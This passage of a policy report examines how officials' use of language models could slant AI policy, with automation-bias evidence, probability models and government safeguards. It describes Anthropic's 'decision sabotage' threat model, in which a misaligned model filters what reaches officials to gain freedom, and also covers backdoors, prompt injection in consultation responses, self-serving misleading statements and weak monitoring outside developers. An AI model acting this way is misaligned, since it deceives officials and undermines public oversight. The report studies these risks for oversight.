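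More recent studies have used language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong answers misled physicians. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which simulated breast cancer assessments, more training strongly protected against automation bias, but the sample was small.

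The evidence on officials is more encouraging. In experiments in the Netherlands, members of the public saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this selective acceptance.

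The researchers suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had recently broken. If so, the effect may fade once the scandal is out of the news. The comparison with a human expert also limits what the result can show, because officials who trust a machine no more than an expert can still accept wrong advice from both.

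*'Just like I thought'* found that Dutch police officers who tried a mock system for predicting crime selectively followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. A government department might therefore find it hardest to remove a slant that agrees with its existing view. For example, officials who already believe that regulation holds back AI companies might correct a summary that exaggerates public demand for strict rules, but accept one that understates it.

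A model's help can also make human decisions worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which people read the files of defendants awaiting trial. Adding an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity.

### Checking claims, noticing omissions and judging balance

A rule that requires human review may not specify what the reviewer should look for. The easiest task is to check each claim against its source. Suppose a briefing contains 30 factual claims. If each one links to the right page and takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs an hour. If the reviewer has to find the sources first and each claim takes 15 minutes, the same task takes a full working day, and an official with only an hour could check just four of the 30 claims.

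*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research on aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were most likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to deal with at once. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to accept the claims that most need checking. Without the source, a reviewer can only judge whether a claim sounds plausible, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones.

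Reviewers find it much harder to notice what is missing than what is wrong, because nothing on the page points to it. They can do it when the original is short and in front of them. The Scottish reviewers, who saw each response beside its labels, added missing themes more than twice as often as they removed wrong ones. No reviewer can compare a two-page briefing with 5,000 submissions in this way.

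Reading a sample helps only with common points. Suppose that five of the 5,000 submissions raise a point that the model left out, and a reviewer reads n submissions chosen at random:

chance of seeing the point ≈ 1 − (1 − n / 5,000)⁵

To have a 95% chance of seeing the point, the reviewer would have to read about 2,250 submissions, which would take three working weeks at three minutes each. If only the hospital engineer made the point, the reviewer would have to read 4,750. A subject expert could instead ask why the briefing doesn't mention incidents in hospitals, then search the submissions for them. This takes minutes, but it only works if the expert thinks to look for hospital incidents and the department has kept the submissions.

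A text can pass both of these checks and still be unbalanced. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) gives an example from a news story about a study of meat sold in South Africa. The human-written summary says that burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. A model's version says that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both can be consistent with the facts, but the wording of the model's version steers readers towards a particular reaction.

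Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether a one-sided summary reflects the submissions or distorts them. In the British copyright consultation, 88% of online respondents supported the same option, so an accurate summary would look lopsided, while one that gave each option equal space would look fair but mislead readers. A reviewer in a hurry has little to judge by except tone, and models can easily produce an even tone.

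The choice of reviewer also matters. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant were three times as likely to call it unbalanced as people who agreed with it. If three reviewers judged independently and noticed imbalance at the same rates as those participants, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 27% if all three agreed with the model and 66% if all three disagreed. A department could therefore improve its checks with little effort by asking someone who opposes the recommendation to read the draft.

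Even a good reviewer may learn little about a model's errors from one document. In the news interviews covered by *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, older models made neutral passages negative about as often as they made negative passages neutral. A reviewer who saw only one of these changes could mistake a random error for a slant. Comparing many summaries with their sources would show which it was, but an evaluation team is better placed to do this than an official working to a deadline.

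### How far the results apply to officials

The assistants in these experiments were far more slanted than most models in the audits. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences suggested by Jakesch and colleagues' assistant supported the intended side. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out whether influence was possible at all. Their results don't show whether a slant one-tenth as strong would have one-tenth of the effect, a smaller effect or none.

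The participants also had less at stake than officials do. Jakesch and colleagues paid people $1.50 for about six minutes of work, and nobody would question them later about their writing. An official's name is on the submission, and colleagues and the minister may challenge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the tool.

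Officials also usually know their subject, whereas Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people knew about. But that knowledge may help only modestly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. In AI policy, where the facts change within months, an official's knowledge can also go out of date.

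Regular use could make officials less careful than the participants, most of whom used the tool only briefly. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while an official may see hundreds of good summaries before a bad one. Several people normally clear a government document, so each has a chance to catch an error, but each may also assume that somebody else has checked, as seems to have happened with South Africa's references.

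A government could test its own officials under more realistic conditions. It could ask policy teams to prepare a briefing, to a normal deadline, from a model's summary of a consultation that has already closed. Some summaries would contain false claims, some would omit important points, and some would be accurate but slanted. Half of the teams would also have the original submissions. The researchers would have to tell the teams that they might be part of a test, without revealing which summaries had been altered.

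## The argument that an assessed technology could shape its own assessment

If language models help to prepare AI policy, a slant in the models could affect the rules that apply to them. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Officials depend on summaries and drafts from language models.
2. The models are slanted on the subject of AI, or could become so.
3. The people who review the text don't reliably correct the slant.
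4. The same few models serve many offices.
5. Policy on AI may therefore drift in one direction without anyone choosing it.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true to some degree. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

### Dependence on model summaries

Officials have many sources of information besides models, which is the best reason to doubt that they depend on them. People who work on AI policy meet companies, go to conferences and read the news. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) expected legislatures and other senior bodies to be slow to adopt language models, partly because the models had no reputation for being highly reliable.

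But a government can depend on a model at a single step. An official who goes to ten meetings about AI will probably not hear about the hospital engineer's patient monitors at any of them, so if a model omits her submission, the official is unlikely to learn of it another way.

Governments can also come to depend on models without deciding to. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have usually built their expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work that models do most efficiently. A department that hands over this work may eventually have few people who can tell when a summary is wrong. Fourie and colleagues add that software often comes with AI tools already switched on, under terms that can change without notice, so officials may rely on a model without knowing it. They advise governments to stay able to do the work without one. Officials at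 Britain's Intellectual Property Office were still able to read 11,520 responses on copyright themselves, but a department that has cut the staff who used to read responses may no longer be able to do so.

### Slant on the subject of AI

The slants that auditors have measured are mostly small, come from artificial tasks and don't all point in the same direction. They therefore don't show whether a current model would slant a real government file on AI policy, or in which direction.

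A slant may appear later, since suppliers often replace their models and each new version may differ. That possibility is a good reason to keep testing, but it isn't evidence that AI policy is already drifting.

Anthropic has noticed small signs of slant in its own models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, mentions that its models tend to be more positive about Anthropic and its leaders than about rival developers. Its broader risk report from the same month describes a variant trained to refuse fewer requests. This variant was mildly more self-serving, for example when it recommended AI systems to users, which led to "somewhat misleading statements". Anthropic stresses that the level of self-serving behavior was still very low, and it uses the variant mainly for testing.

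Officials would not normally encounter that variant, but suppliers do adapt models for government. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov, its model for classified work, to refuse less. The company found that the model cooperated more with requests that would normally count as misuse, but found little or no change in deception or sabotage.

### Review by officials

The Institute for Government compares checking a model's work to checking another official's, since people also make mistakes and have biases. This is a strong objection, because ministries have always received slanted drafts and have several layers of clearance to deal with them.

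Reviewers have a mixed record in experiments, and they know less about a model than about a colleague. After a year or two, a senior official knows that one member of the team always favours new spending, and reads his drafts with that in mind. But a supplier can replace a model overnight, and what the reviewer learned about the old one may not apply to the new one.

A reviewer also sees too few documents to recognise a modest slant. Suppose that fair summaries leave out the strongest argument for regulation 20% of the time, because space is short, and that a slanted model leaves it out 30% of the time. A reviewer who reads ten of the model's summaries and notices every omission will find three on average, compared with two in ten fair summaries. But ten fair summaries would also contain at least three omissions 32% of the time.

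Across 1,000 summaries, the slanted model would leave out the argument about 300 times instead of 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A department could count the omissions only if it kept the summaries and the submissions they were based on, but Redbox stored what users entered for only 30 days.

### One model for many offices

Suppose ten offices receive the same file containing an important warning, and each office has an analyst who misses such warnings with probability 0.2. If the analysts work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If one model with the same miss rate filters the file for all ten offices, the chance is one in five. These numbers and the variations below are illustrative.

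In both cases, an average of two offices miss the warning. The shared model makes no more mistakes than the analysts, but when it misses the warning, every office misses it, so nobody raises the alarm.

Real analysts are not independent, of course. Many of them went to the same universities, read the same newspapers and hear from the same lobbyists. Suppose that for a share *s* of warnings, the ten analysts either all notice or all miss the warning, and that they act independently on the rest:

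chance that all ten miss = s × 0.2 + (1 − s) × 0.2¹⁰

If *s* is 10%, all ten analysts will miss a warning in about one case in 50. Sharing even a few blind spots therefore removes most of their enormous advantage, although they are still ten times less likely than the model to fail together.

| Who reads the file | Chance that all ten offices miss the warning | Average number of offices that miss it |
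|---|---|---|
| Ten independent analysts | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| Ten analysts with some shared blind spots | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| One model, as accurate as an analyst | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| One better model, which misses 5% of warnings | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

The last row shows what a government might gain from a shared model. Independent readers are much safer if an office that spots a warning can alert the others. But if each office relies only on its own reader, the better model is preferable because fewer offices miss the warning on average. A shared error is also easier to fix once found, because the supplier can correct it for all ten offices at once.

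Rival models can check each other, but this helps less if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three models each miss 20% of warnings. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same warning only once in 125 cases. But all 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' tests leaned towards AI, so rival models can share this bias. If the three models succeed or fail together on half of the warnings, and independently on the rest, all three will miss about one warning in ten, which is still half the failure rate of a single model.

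Most governments are somewhere between these extremes. Ten offices that each run the same model with their own instructions will get somewhat different summaries, and some officials will read the original file.

### From slanted briefings to drifting policy

Slanted briefings might not shift AI policy, even if every office received them, because many people contest that policy. Other departments object to drafts, companies and campaigners lobby, journalists ask questions, and ministers often have firm views before anyone briefs them. When Canada's innovation ministry published a summary that played down disagreements, outsiders pointed this out within weeks.

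Outsiders seldom see the briefings that ministers receive. Officials in other departments see more of them, but they may comment on a draft using the same model its writers used.

Opponents don't have to catch every slant to keep policy roughly in place. Imagine that each revision of a country's AI rules starts from the previous version, and that slanted briefings move it one point towards leniency on a 100-point scale. Before the next revision, opponents undo a share *k* of all the drift so far:

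new drift = (1 − k) × old drift + 1

The drift eventually settles at 1/*k* points, where *k* is the share of it that opponents undo each time. If they undo a quarter, it stops at four points, which few people would notice. If they undo only 5%, it reaches 20. The danger therefore depends at least as much on the strength of the opposition as on the size of the slant.

### Three possible causes of a slant

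A slant could be unintended, or it could come from a vendor or outsider who shaped the model, or from a misaligned model (one that has acquired aims its developers didn't intend).

| Cause | How it might happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended slant | The training favours one side and nobody notices | Auditors have measured several slants, most of them small |
| A vendor or outsider | Someone alters the training, the standing instructions or the text the model reads | Some models favour their makers, but nobody has shown that this was deliberate |
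| A misaligned model | The model selects information to serve an aim of its own | In February 2026 Anthropic had seen no viable attempt by its recent models |

An unintended slant is the most likely of the three, because it requires no motive or skill, and it is the easiest to test for.

A vendor has a motive to shape its model's advice on AI policy, but it could lose its government contracts if a single employee leaked what it had done. A foreign state might be less cautious and could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. In its February risk report, Anthropic says it has seen no successful attack of this kind and considers one unlikely to succeed. But it can't fully rule one out, because it sees little of how governments use its models and so can't test them in realistic conditions. Outsiders may also be able to influence a model's advice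 without access to its training. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was susceptible to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text the model will read, such as a consultation response.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the reasoning as being that an attacker would have to get past Anthropic's monitoring and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe anyway, and calls this unsatisfying. The point about motive is especially weak for government advice, because a state could want to tilt a rival's AI policy without wanting a catastrophe.

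### What Anthropic's risk reports say about governments

In several reports, Anthropic has assessed the possibility of "decision sabotage", in which a misaligned model used in government shapes the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. The model does this to influence government action in its own interests, for example to gain more freedom to act. Anthropic believes that, outside AI developers, most of the risk of catastrophic sabotage comes from the use of models in governments.

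To shape its own assessment, a model would have to choose what to show officials across many interactions without arousing suspicion. Anthropic gives three reasons to doubt this would happen and rates how much reassurance each provides.

| Reason for reassurance | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments make limited use of the models | Strong | Moderate |
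| The model has no consistent harmful goals | Strong | Strong |
| Users would have a fairly good chance of noticing | Moderate | Weak |
| Overall sabotage risk, inside and outside government | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible |

Within months, Anthropic became less confident in two of its three reasons, although it hardly changed the wording of its arguments for them. It also lowered its estimate of how often a model would have to act, from nearly every opportunity to many interactions. In 2026 the case therefore rested mainly on Anthropic's judgement that the model lacked harmful goals. Anthropic based that judgement on an extensive audit of the model's general behaviour, but on only "a few very lightweight assessments" of how it would behave in government.

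Claude models helped run and score that audit. Anthropic trusts them mainly because its staff spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. The August report also includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The assessed technology therefore already plays a small part in its own assessment, though Anthropic is open about this.

The February reports also assume that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for it to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic would reconsider if it learned that a government using Claude relied this heavily on any language model, including another company's. The US Department of Transportation's plan to have Gemini write most of its regulations comes fairly close to this condition, though nobody has shown that the department carried it out. Anthropic may also struggle to detect such reliance, because governments keep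 few records of what their officials ask models to do.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview covers only use inside Anthropic, so it does not discuss governments. The August report does, and treats serious harm from use outside Anthropic as less likely than harm from use inside it. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's reason is that outsiders use the models less and more conservatively. Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change reflects those incidents and provides little evidence about advice to ministers.

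In some of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

Much of the August report's case depends on the claim that current models are bad at hiding misbehaviour, so Anthropic would probably have seen it if it had happened. This argument is weaker where monitoring is weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model distorts its advice. If monitoring would catch this 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would catch it only 10% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance only to about 9%. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude fairly closely, but it is much less able to monitor use by governments.

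Anthropic was blunter about these limits when it prepared to sell shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged, in an October 2026 filing to the US financial regulator, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. A slight slant spread over hundreds of briefings would be both. But companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the disclosure isn't an estimate of how likely the problem is.

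METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) lists decisions within major governments among the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe METR's review of the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication, though they say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning but can't show what Claude does when a ministry uses it.

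### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that current trends and incentives could cause people to lose influence over the main systems of society little by little, and that this could end in catastrophe. The danger it describes requires neither a hostile model nor a sudden advance in AI.

A ministry might have sensible reasons for each step. Officials have a model read the consultation responses because there are too many for them to read, then have it draft the options because it already has the material. Other departments use a model to comment because the drafts now arrive faster. People end up with less say over AI policy, though nobody decided that they should. In the drift calculation, *k*, the share of the drift that opponents undo, would then fall every year, and even a small, constant slant would move policy further and further.

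*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalls, or a scandal makes officials more careful, the process may stop. A slow change also gives governments time to reverse it, as long as they still have staff who can do the work.

The slower version is hard to test, because one year of evidence cannot confirm or refute a long trend. Governments could at least watch for signs of it, such as how often ministers reject an option that a model drafted, or whether a team can still analyse a consultation by hand.

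Kulveit and colleagues say they used Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper. Fourie and colleagues, who warn about dependency and the loss of skills, also used a language model for theirs. This suggests that knowing about the risks won't be enough to stop people from using the tools, though it doesn't make either argument wrong.

### The case for regulators using language models

A regulator that avoids language models will still get slanted advice. If it has few technical staff, it will have to rely on AI companies and their lobbyists to explain the companies' products. In Canada, an investor in Cohere sat on the government's task force and argued for public support for companies like Cohere. A model with a slight slant might be an improvement on this, but readers find it easier to discount a lobbyist's slant than a model's.

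The Institute for Government thinks the potential benefits of language models are too large to ignore, and that if the civil service doesn't guide their adoption, officials will use them haphazardly and increase the risks. A ban could have a similar effect, since some officials would probably use personal accounts that their department can't see.

Models can also expose human bias. Fourie and colleagues suggest using them to question officials' interpretations of the evidence, much as Michael Geist did with Canada's summary.

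Regulators may fall behind the companies they oversee. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's models write a growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research. If AI companies work faster every year and regulators don't, rules will be out of date by the time they take effect.

Some tasks don't need a model, though. Anthropic's August risk report has 186 pages, which an official could read in a little over nine hours at three minutes a page, and it is important enough for a regulator to have someone read all of it. A model would be more useful for comparing it with all the earlier reports and with other companies' reports. It could find in minutes that Anthropic had changed "strong" to "moderate" in its section on governments, and an official could confirm this by looking at two pages.

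## Which safeguards governments have adopted, and what each one covers

Governments that let officials use language models usually tell them to check the output. Some also ban officials from using models to write certain documents, publish registers of their tools, or put neutrality clauses in contracts with suppliers. Most of these safeguards address mistakes and data leaks. They do less about slant, and even less about distortion that serves a supplier or the system itself.

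### Human review and named responsibility

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles for officials who use AI. Under a shorter version that was online in July 2026, officials "must verify" a model's outputs, and people must validate "all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The second requirement may not cover a summary of consultation responses, because a summary isn't a decision, even if a minister bases a decision on it.

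It isn't entirely clear whether officials should follow the Playbook or the AI Knowledge Hub, a government website launched in May 2025. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the hub "supersedes" the Playbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Civil Service* (2026). But the hub's index, the UK government's *How-tos and resources*, describes its pages as complementing and updating the Playbook. In July 2026 the entries on governance, legal concerns and security were still labelled "draft from playbook".

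The Lords question was about what measures ensure accuracy when officials use AI to draft policy advice. The minister replied that more than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in a training programme over five months, and that departments run large pilots to see how well AI performs. That is nearly two-fifths of the workforce, based on the size implied by the People Survey. But attendance doesn't show whether officials check their briefings after the training, and a pilot that measures a tool's average performance doesn't show whether a particular submission is accurate.

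In September 2026 the government published a draft of another guide, fewer than 600 words long. According to Tom's Hardware's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*, the guide reminds officials to check outputs and follow their department's own AI policy, and makes them responsible for any content or decision that AI contributed to. It also tells them to use as few prompts as possible, to save energy. That could discourage officials from asking the model what a summary left out, which is a useful check.

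Other governments have similar rules. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* tells staff to review and validate outputs before using them, and keeps people responsible for decisions. The Government of Canada's one-page summary for federal staff, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, asks them to take responsibility for what they prepare using AI and advises them to write instructions that produce "comprehensive, impartial responses". The latter advice is closer to a rule against slant, but telling models to be neutral made almost no difference in Lehr and colleagues' tests.

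Canada also has a longer *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, now in its second version, meant to help federal institutions comply with existing laws on matters such as privacy and human rights. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to read the guide before they adopt AI. Both documents are advisory and support older laws and policies.

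Human review works best against random errors that a reviewer can see, such as a fabricated reference or a wrong label. The experiments on readers suggest that it is much weaker against slant and omissions. The UK government's earliest guidance, *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, addressed these problems better than the ten principles do. Until a new framework replaced it in January 2024, it told officials to consider whether a summary was "missing key information" and whether it reflected the overall sentiment of the original. The ten principles ask officials to verify outputs and monitor bias, but don't mention omissions.

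Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to check carefully. In Ireland's enterprise department, for example, staff "remain 100 per cent responsible for all outputs". But it is hard to hold an official responsible for an omission she had no practical way of noticing, such as a point made in five of 5,000 submissions. She would probably be blamed for a false reference, so she has more reason to look for those than for missing arguments.

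### Bans on certain documents

Irish ministers described their departments' AI rules in parliamentary answers, which The Irish Times reported in April 2026. Several departments do not allow AI to write official documents, but the exact limits differ between departments.

| Irish department | What AI may not do | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Generate memos for Government, parliamentary answers, ministerial representations or ministerial speeches | Serve as an aid |
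| Public Expenditure | Generate material for the same four kinds of document | Initial background research |
| Transport | Help draft parliamentary answers or public representations | Produce first drafts of some official documents |
| Foreign Affairs | Generate policy documents, speeches, parliamentary answers, press releases or other published documents | Not stated |
| Health | Directly create official documents | Contribute, if the department has approved a business case |
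| Enterprise | No document named | Research, first drafts and support for decisions |

These are internal rules for staff, and their wording varies in strength. Under the finance department's interim strategy, AI "should not" generate official content, while the transport minister said his department's guidelines "specifically prohibit" certain uses. Some ministers described their department's practice rather than a rule. The Taoiseach said his department did not use AI to write speeches or parliamentary answers and was still developing a strategy.

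The ministers' answers are also the only evidence that staff comply. A department would struggle to check this, because tests for machine-written text are unreliable on a single document and can't detect whether a model influenced what an official chose to write about.

Most of the bans cover only the last step of policy work, writing the document. An official at the public expenditure department could ask Copilot for background on compulsory testing of AI models, read a one-sided answer, and write the memo herself without breaking the rule. The slant could still reach the minister. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position.

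Generating a document is also hard to separate from helping with one. The finance department would apparently have allowed what Andy Burnham's aide did on the train, since he asked ChatGPT about an existing draft of a speech. The transport department avoids some of this difficulty by not allowing any use of AI in drafting parliamentary answers. But it allows AI to write first drafts of other official documents, where a model could have more effect on policy. A parliamentary answer mostly reports what the government has done, and an MP can challenge it, whereas the first draft of a policy paper may determine which options anyone considers.

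Britain once had a similar ban. Guidance that the government replaced in 2024 told officials not to use public chatbots to write a paper about changing a policy. The concern was confidentiality rather than the quality of the advice, because the official would have to type in a position that the government had not announced. That concern no longer applied to departments once they had secure tools.

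Government Communications' *Generative AI policy* explicitly allows British government press officers to use AI for first drafts, including those of press releases, provided they use it ethically and responsibly. Irish diplomats, by contrast, may not generate press releases with AI.

### Disclosure and public registers

UK central departments must use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a public register with a standard form. The Playbook requires them to publish information about any algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. The requirement also covers some arm's length bodies, such as agencies and regulators, and the government encourages the rest of the public sector to take part. Consult and Redbox have records because of this standard.

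A published record can still give readers the wrong idea about a tool. In May 2026, a year after the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its record of Consult, the record still gave the tool's phase as "pre-deployment" and mentioned only a limited number of test users, although officials had by then used Consult on the Scottish cosmetics consultation, the benefits consultation and the water review.

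In the record, DSIT warns that bias in a model's training data could distort the analysis of responses about sensitive topics such as race and gender. As precautions, DSIT's developers reviewed the input data and asked experts in other departments to assess the output. DSIT does not mention that a supplier could have an interest in the subject of a consultation.

A register describes tools, so it doesn't show whether a model helped write a particular policy paper. Ireland's children's department covers individual texts by requiring staff to disclose any use of AI to generate content. Britain's earlier guidance was more specific and required officials to cite the tool in a footnote, with its web address and any sources they had given it. A footnote stays with a text when someone copies the page, unlike the label that DBT Assist shows on an official's screen.

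Under the ten principles, officials should be open with the public about how they use AI, but the principles don't mention footnotes. The draft guide of September 2026 includes a request for staff to declare every use of AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Non dire grazie all'AI, lo chiede anche il Governo UK*. This may partly restore the old rule.

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the lists contained 2,133 uses at the start of 2025. The Trump administration took them off a government website but kept the annual requirement in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). No new lists had been published by the November 2025 deadline. By late March 2026 some agencies had published theirs,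 but the combined list was still incomplete. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for more disclosure, but the missed deadline is easy to verify and is the clearest evidence of non-compliance with any of these rules.

Disclosure can help outsiders find errors, though it doesn't remove them. In Canada, critics could test the ministry's summary because they also had the submissions. A bare statement that "AI helped prepare this document" would have been much less useful to them.

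### Approved tools and limits on data

Many governments restrict which tools their staff may use and what they may type into them. Ireland's children's department allows only approved tools, and its health department requires an approved business case before staff use generative AI for official work. The US Senate has approved three assistants. Britain's early guidance barred officials from entering classified or sensitive information, or anything that revealed what the government intended to do, into a public chatbot.

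The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has written similar limits into contracts. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a clause in force since 19 October 2026 restricts where suppliers may store and process government data. Suppliers may not use the data to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly allows this, and they must keep the data separate from other customers'.

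These limits protect secrets, but a department that keeps every document on its own servers can still receive slanted summaries of them. The training restriction might help slightly when a supplier has a stake in the policy, because a company that can't learn from the drafts of an AI law has less chance to tailor its products or lobbying to them.

Security rules address one kind of deliberate distortion. The UK's ten principles mention prompt injection, such as hiding a line in a consultation response that tells the model to rank the sender's points first, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Officials are supposed to counter both with security testing and content filters. The principles apply to every AI project, so they don't show whether anyone has tested a particular consultation tool against these attacks.

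GSA also tries to limit the influence of foreign governments. Suppliers must use systems developed and run in the United States as much as possible, and disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request. The disclosure rule does not cover changes an American company makes to its own model to suit its own interests.

### Reading by people

The strongest protection against a slanted model is for people to read the submissions themselves. British officials did this for the copyright consultation, but the government committed to it only for that consultation.

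Australia used AI to help analyse responses to its consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), staff removed personal details from the submissions and let respondents opt out. AI tools then summarised the themes, and staff checked the results against the original texts. People also read every response, and the team compared the AI results with an analysis done without AI.

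Using both methods is more expensive than using either alone, and the tools' faults added to the work. The team had trouble getting the analysed data out of the software, could not predict the costs, and needed technical specialists. But the comparison gave the team a way to see what the models changed in a consultation about AI, which neither Britain nor Canada had. The OECD's favourable description contains no figures, so it doesn't show how often the two analyses disagreed or whether the disagreements favoured one side.

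British law may eventually require officials to read every consultation response. In its record of Consult, DSIT mentions legal concerns about using AI while "preserving the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered". It was still discussing these concerns with lawyers and other departments when it published the record. If a court decided that an official must read each response, tools like Consult could only assist the readers.

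When officials read the responses themselves, the model's errors, slant and aims can't affect that step, but the officials' own still can. If the team reads 11,520 responses by hand and then asks a chatbot to draft the options paper, this safeguard doesn't cover the drafting.

### Several models

Majority voting, which the UK transport department uses in its Consultation Analysis Tool, works well against random errors. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of responses, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

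chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the three models all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model. This risk is greater for the transport department because all its models belong to the Gemini family.

The Department for Transport uses human review as well as voting. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* covers a report from the Alan Turing Institute, whose researchers chose to spend scarce staff time reviewing the list of themes. They say that with this review, the chance of finding all the true main themes approaches 100%. This claim covers only main themes, so it offers little reassurance to people who made points that few others raised.

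Another precaution is to leave respondents' age, ethnicity and similar details out of the models' instructions. The way people write can still affect a model's output, and the researchers acknowledge that it may do worse on poor English or slang. Computer Weekly reports that the tool was systematically less accurate for certain groups, but the department's evaluation found no consistent pattern. Neither account covers whether the tool treats arguments for and against regulation equally.

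Individual teams decide whether to use several models, and many officials don't have that option. According to a note in the draft British guide, reported by Punto Informatico, Microsoft doesn't let users choose the model in Copilot.

### Procurement terms on neutrality

The United States has gone furthest in writing neutrality into contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply them.

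The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asked for them or can easily see them.

The memorandum binds executive agencies but does not cover national security systems. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

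Suppliers must provide at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency may ask for more, including the standing instructions the supplier gives the model and the results of bias tests. One example in the memorandum is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Testers could use the same method to detect whether a model favours its maker by changing the company's name instead of the politics.

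The neutrality principle doesn't cover bias in a developer's own favor well. A model that gives answers that are mild about its developer's scandals isn't obviously partisan or ideological, and the ban on intentional encoding doesn't apply if the developer didn't intend the bias. An agency could argue that such a model breaches the truth-seeking principle, but that would be difficult if each answer was accurate and the bias lay only in which facts the model included.

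Hickok criticises the memorandum because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves. It also asks agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they extend them. She points out that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. If no agency changes that contract early, the new terms might not apply to it until about March 2027, roughly nine months before the memorandum expires.

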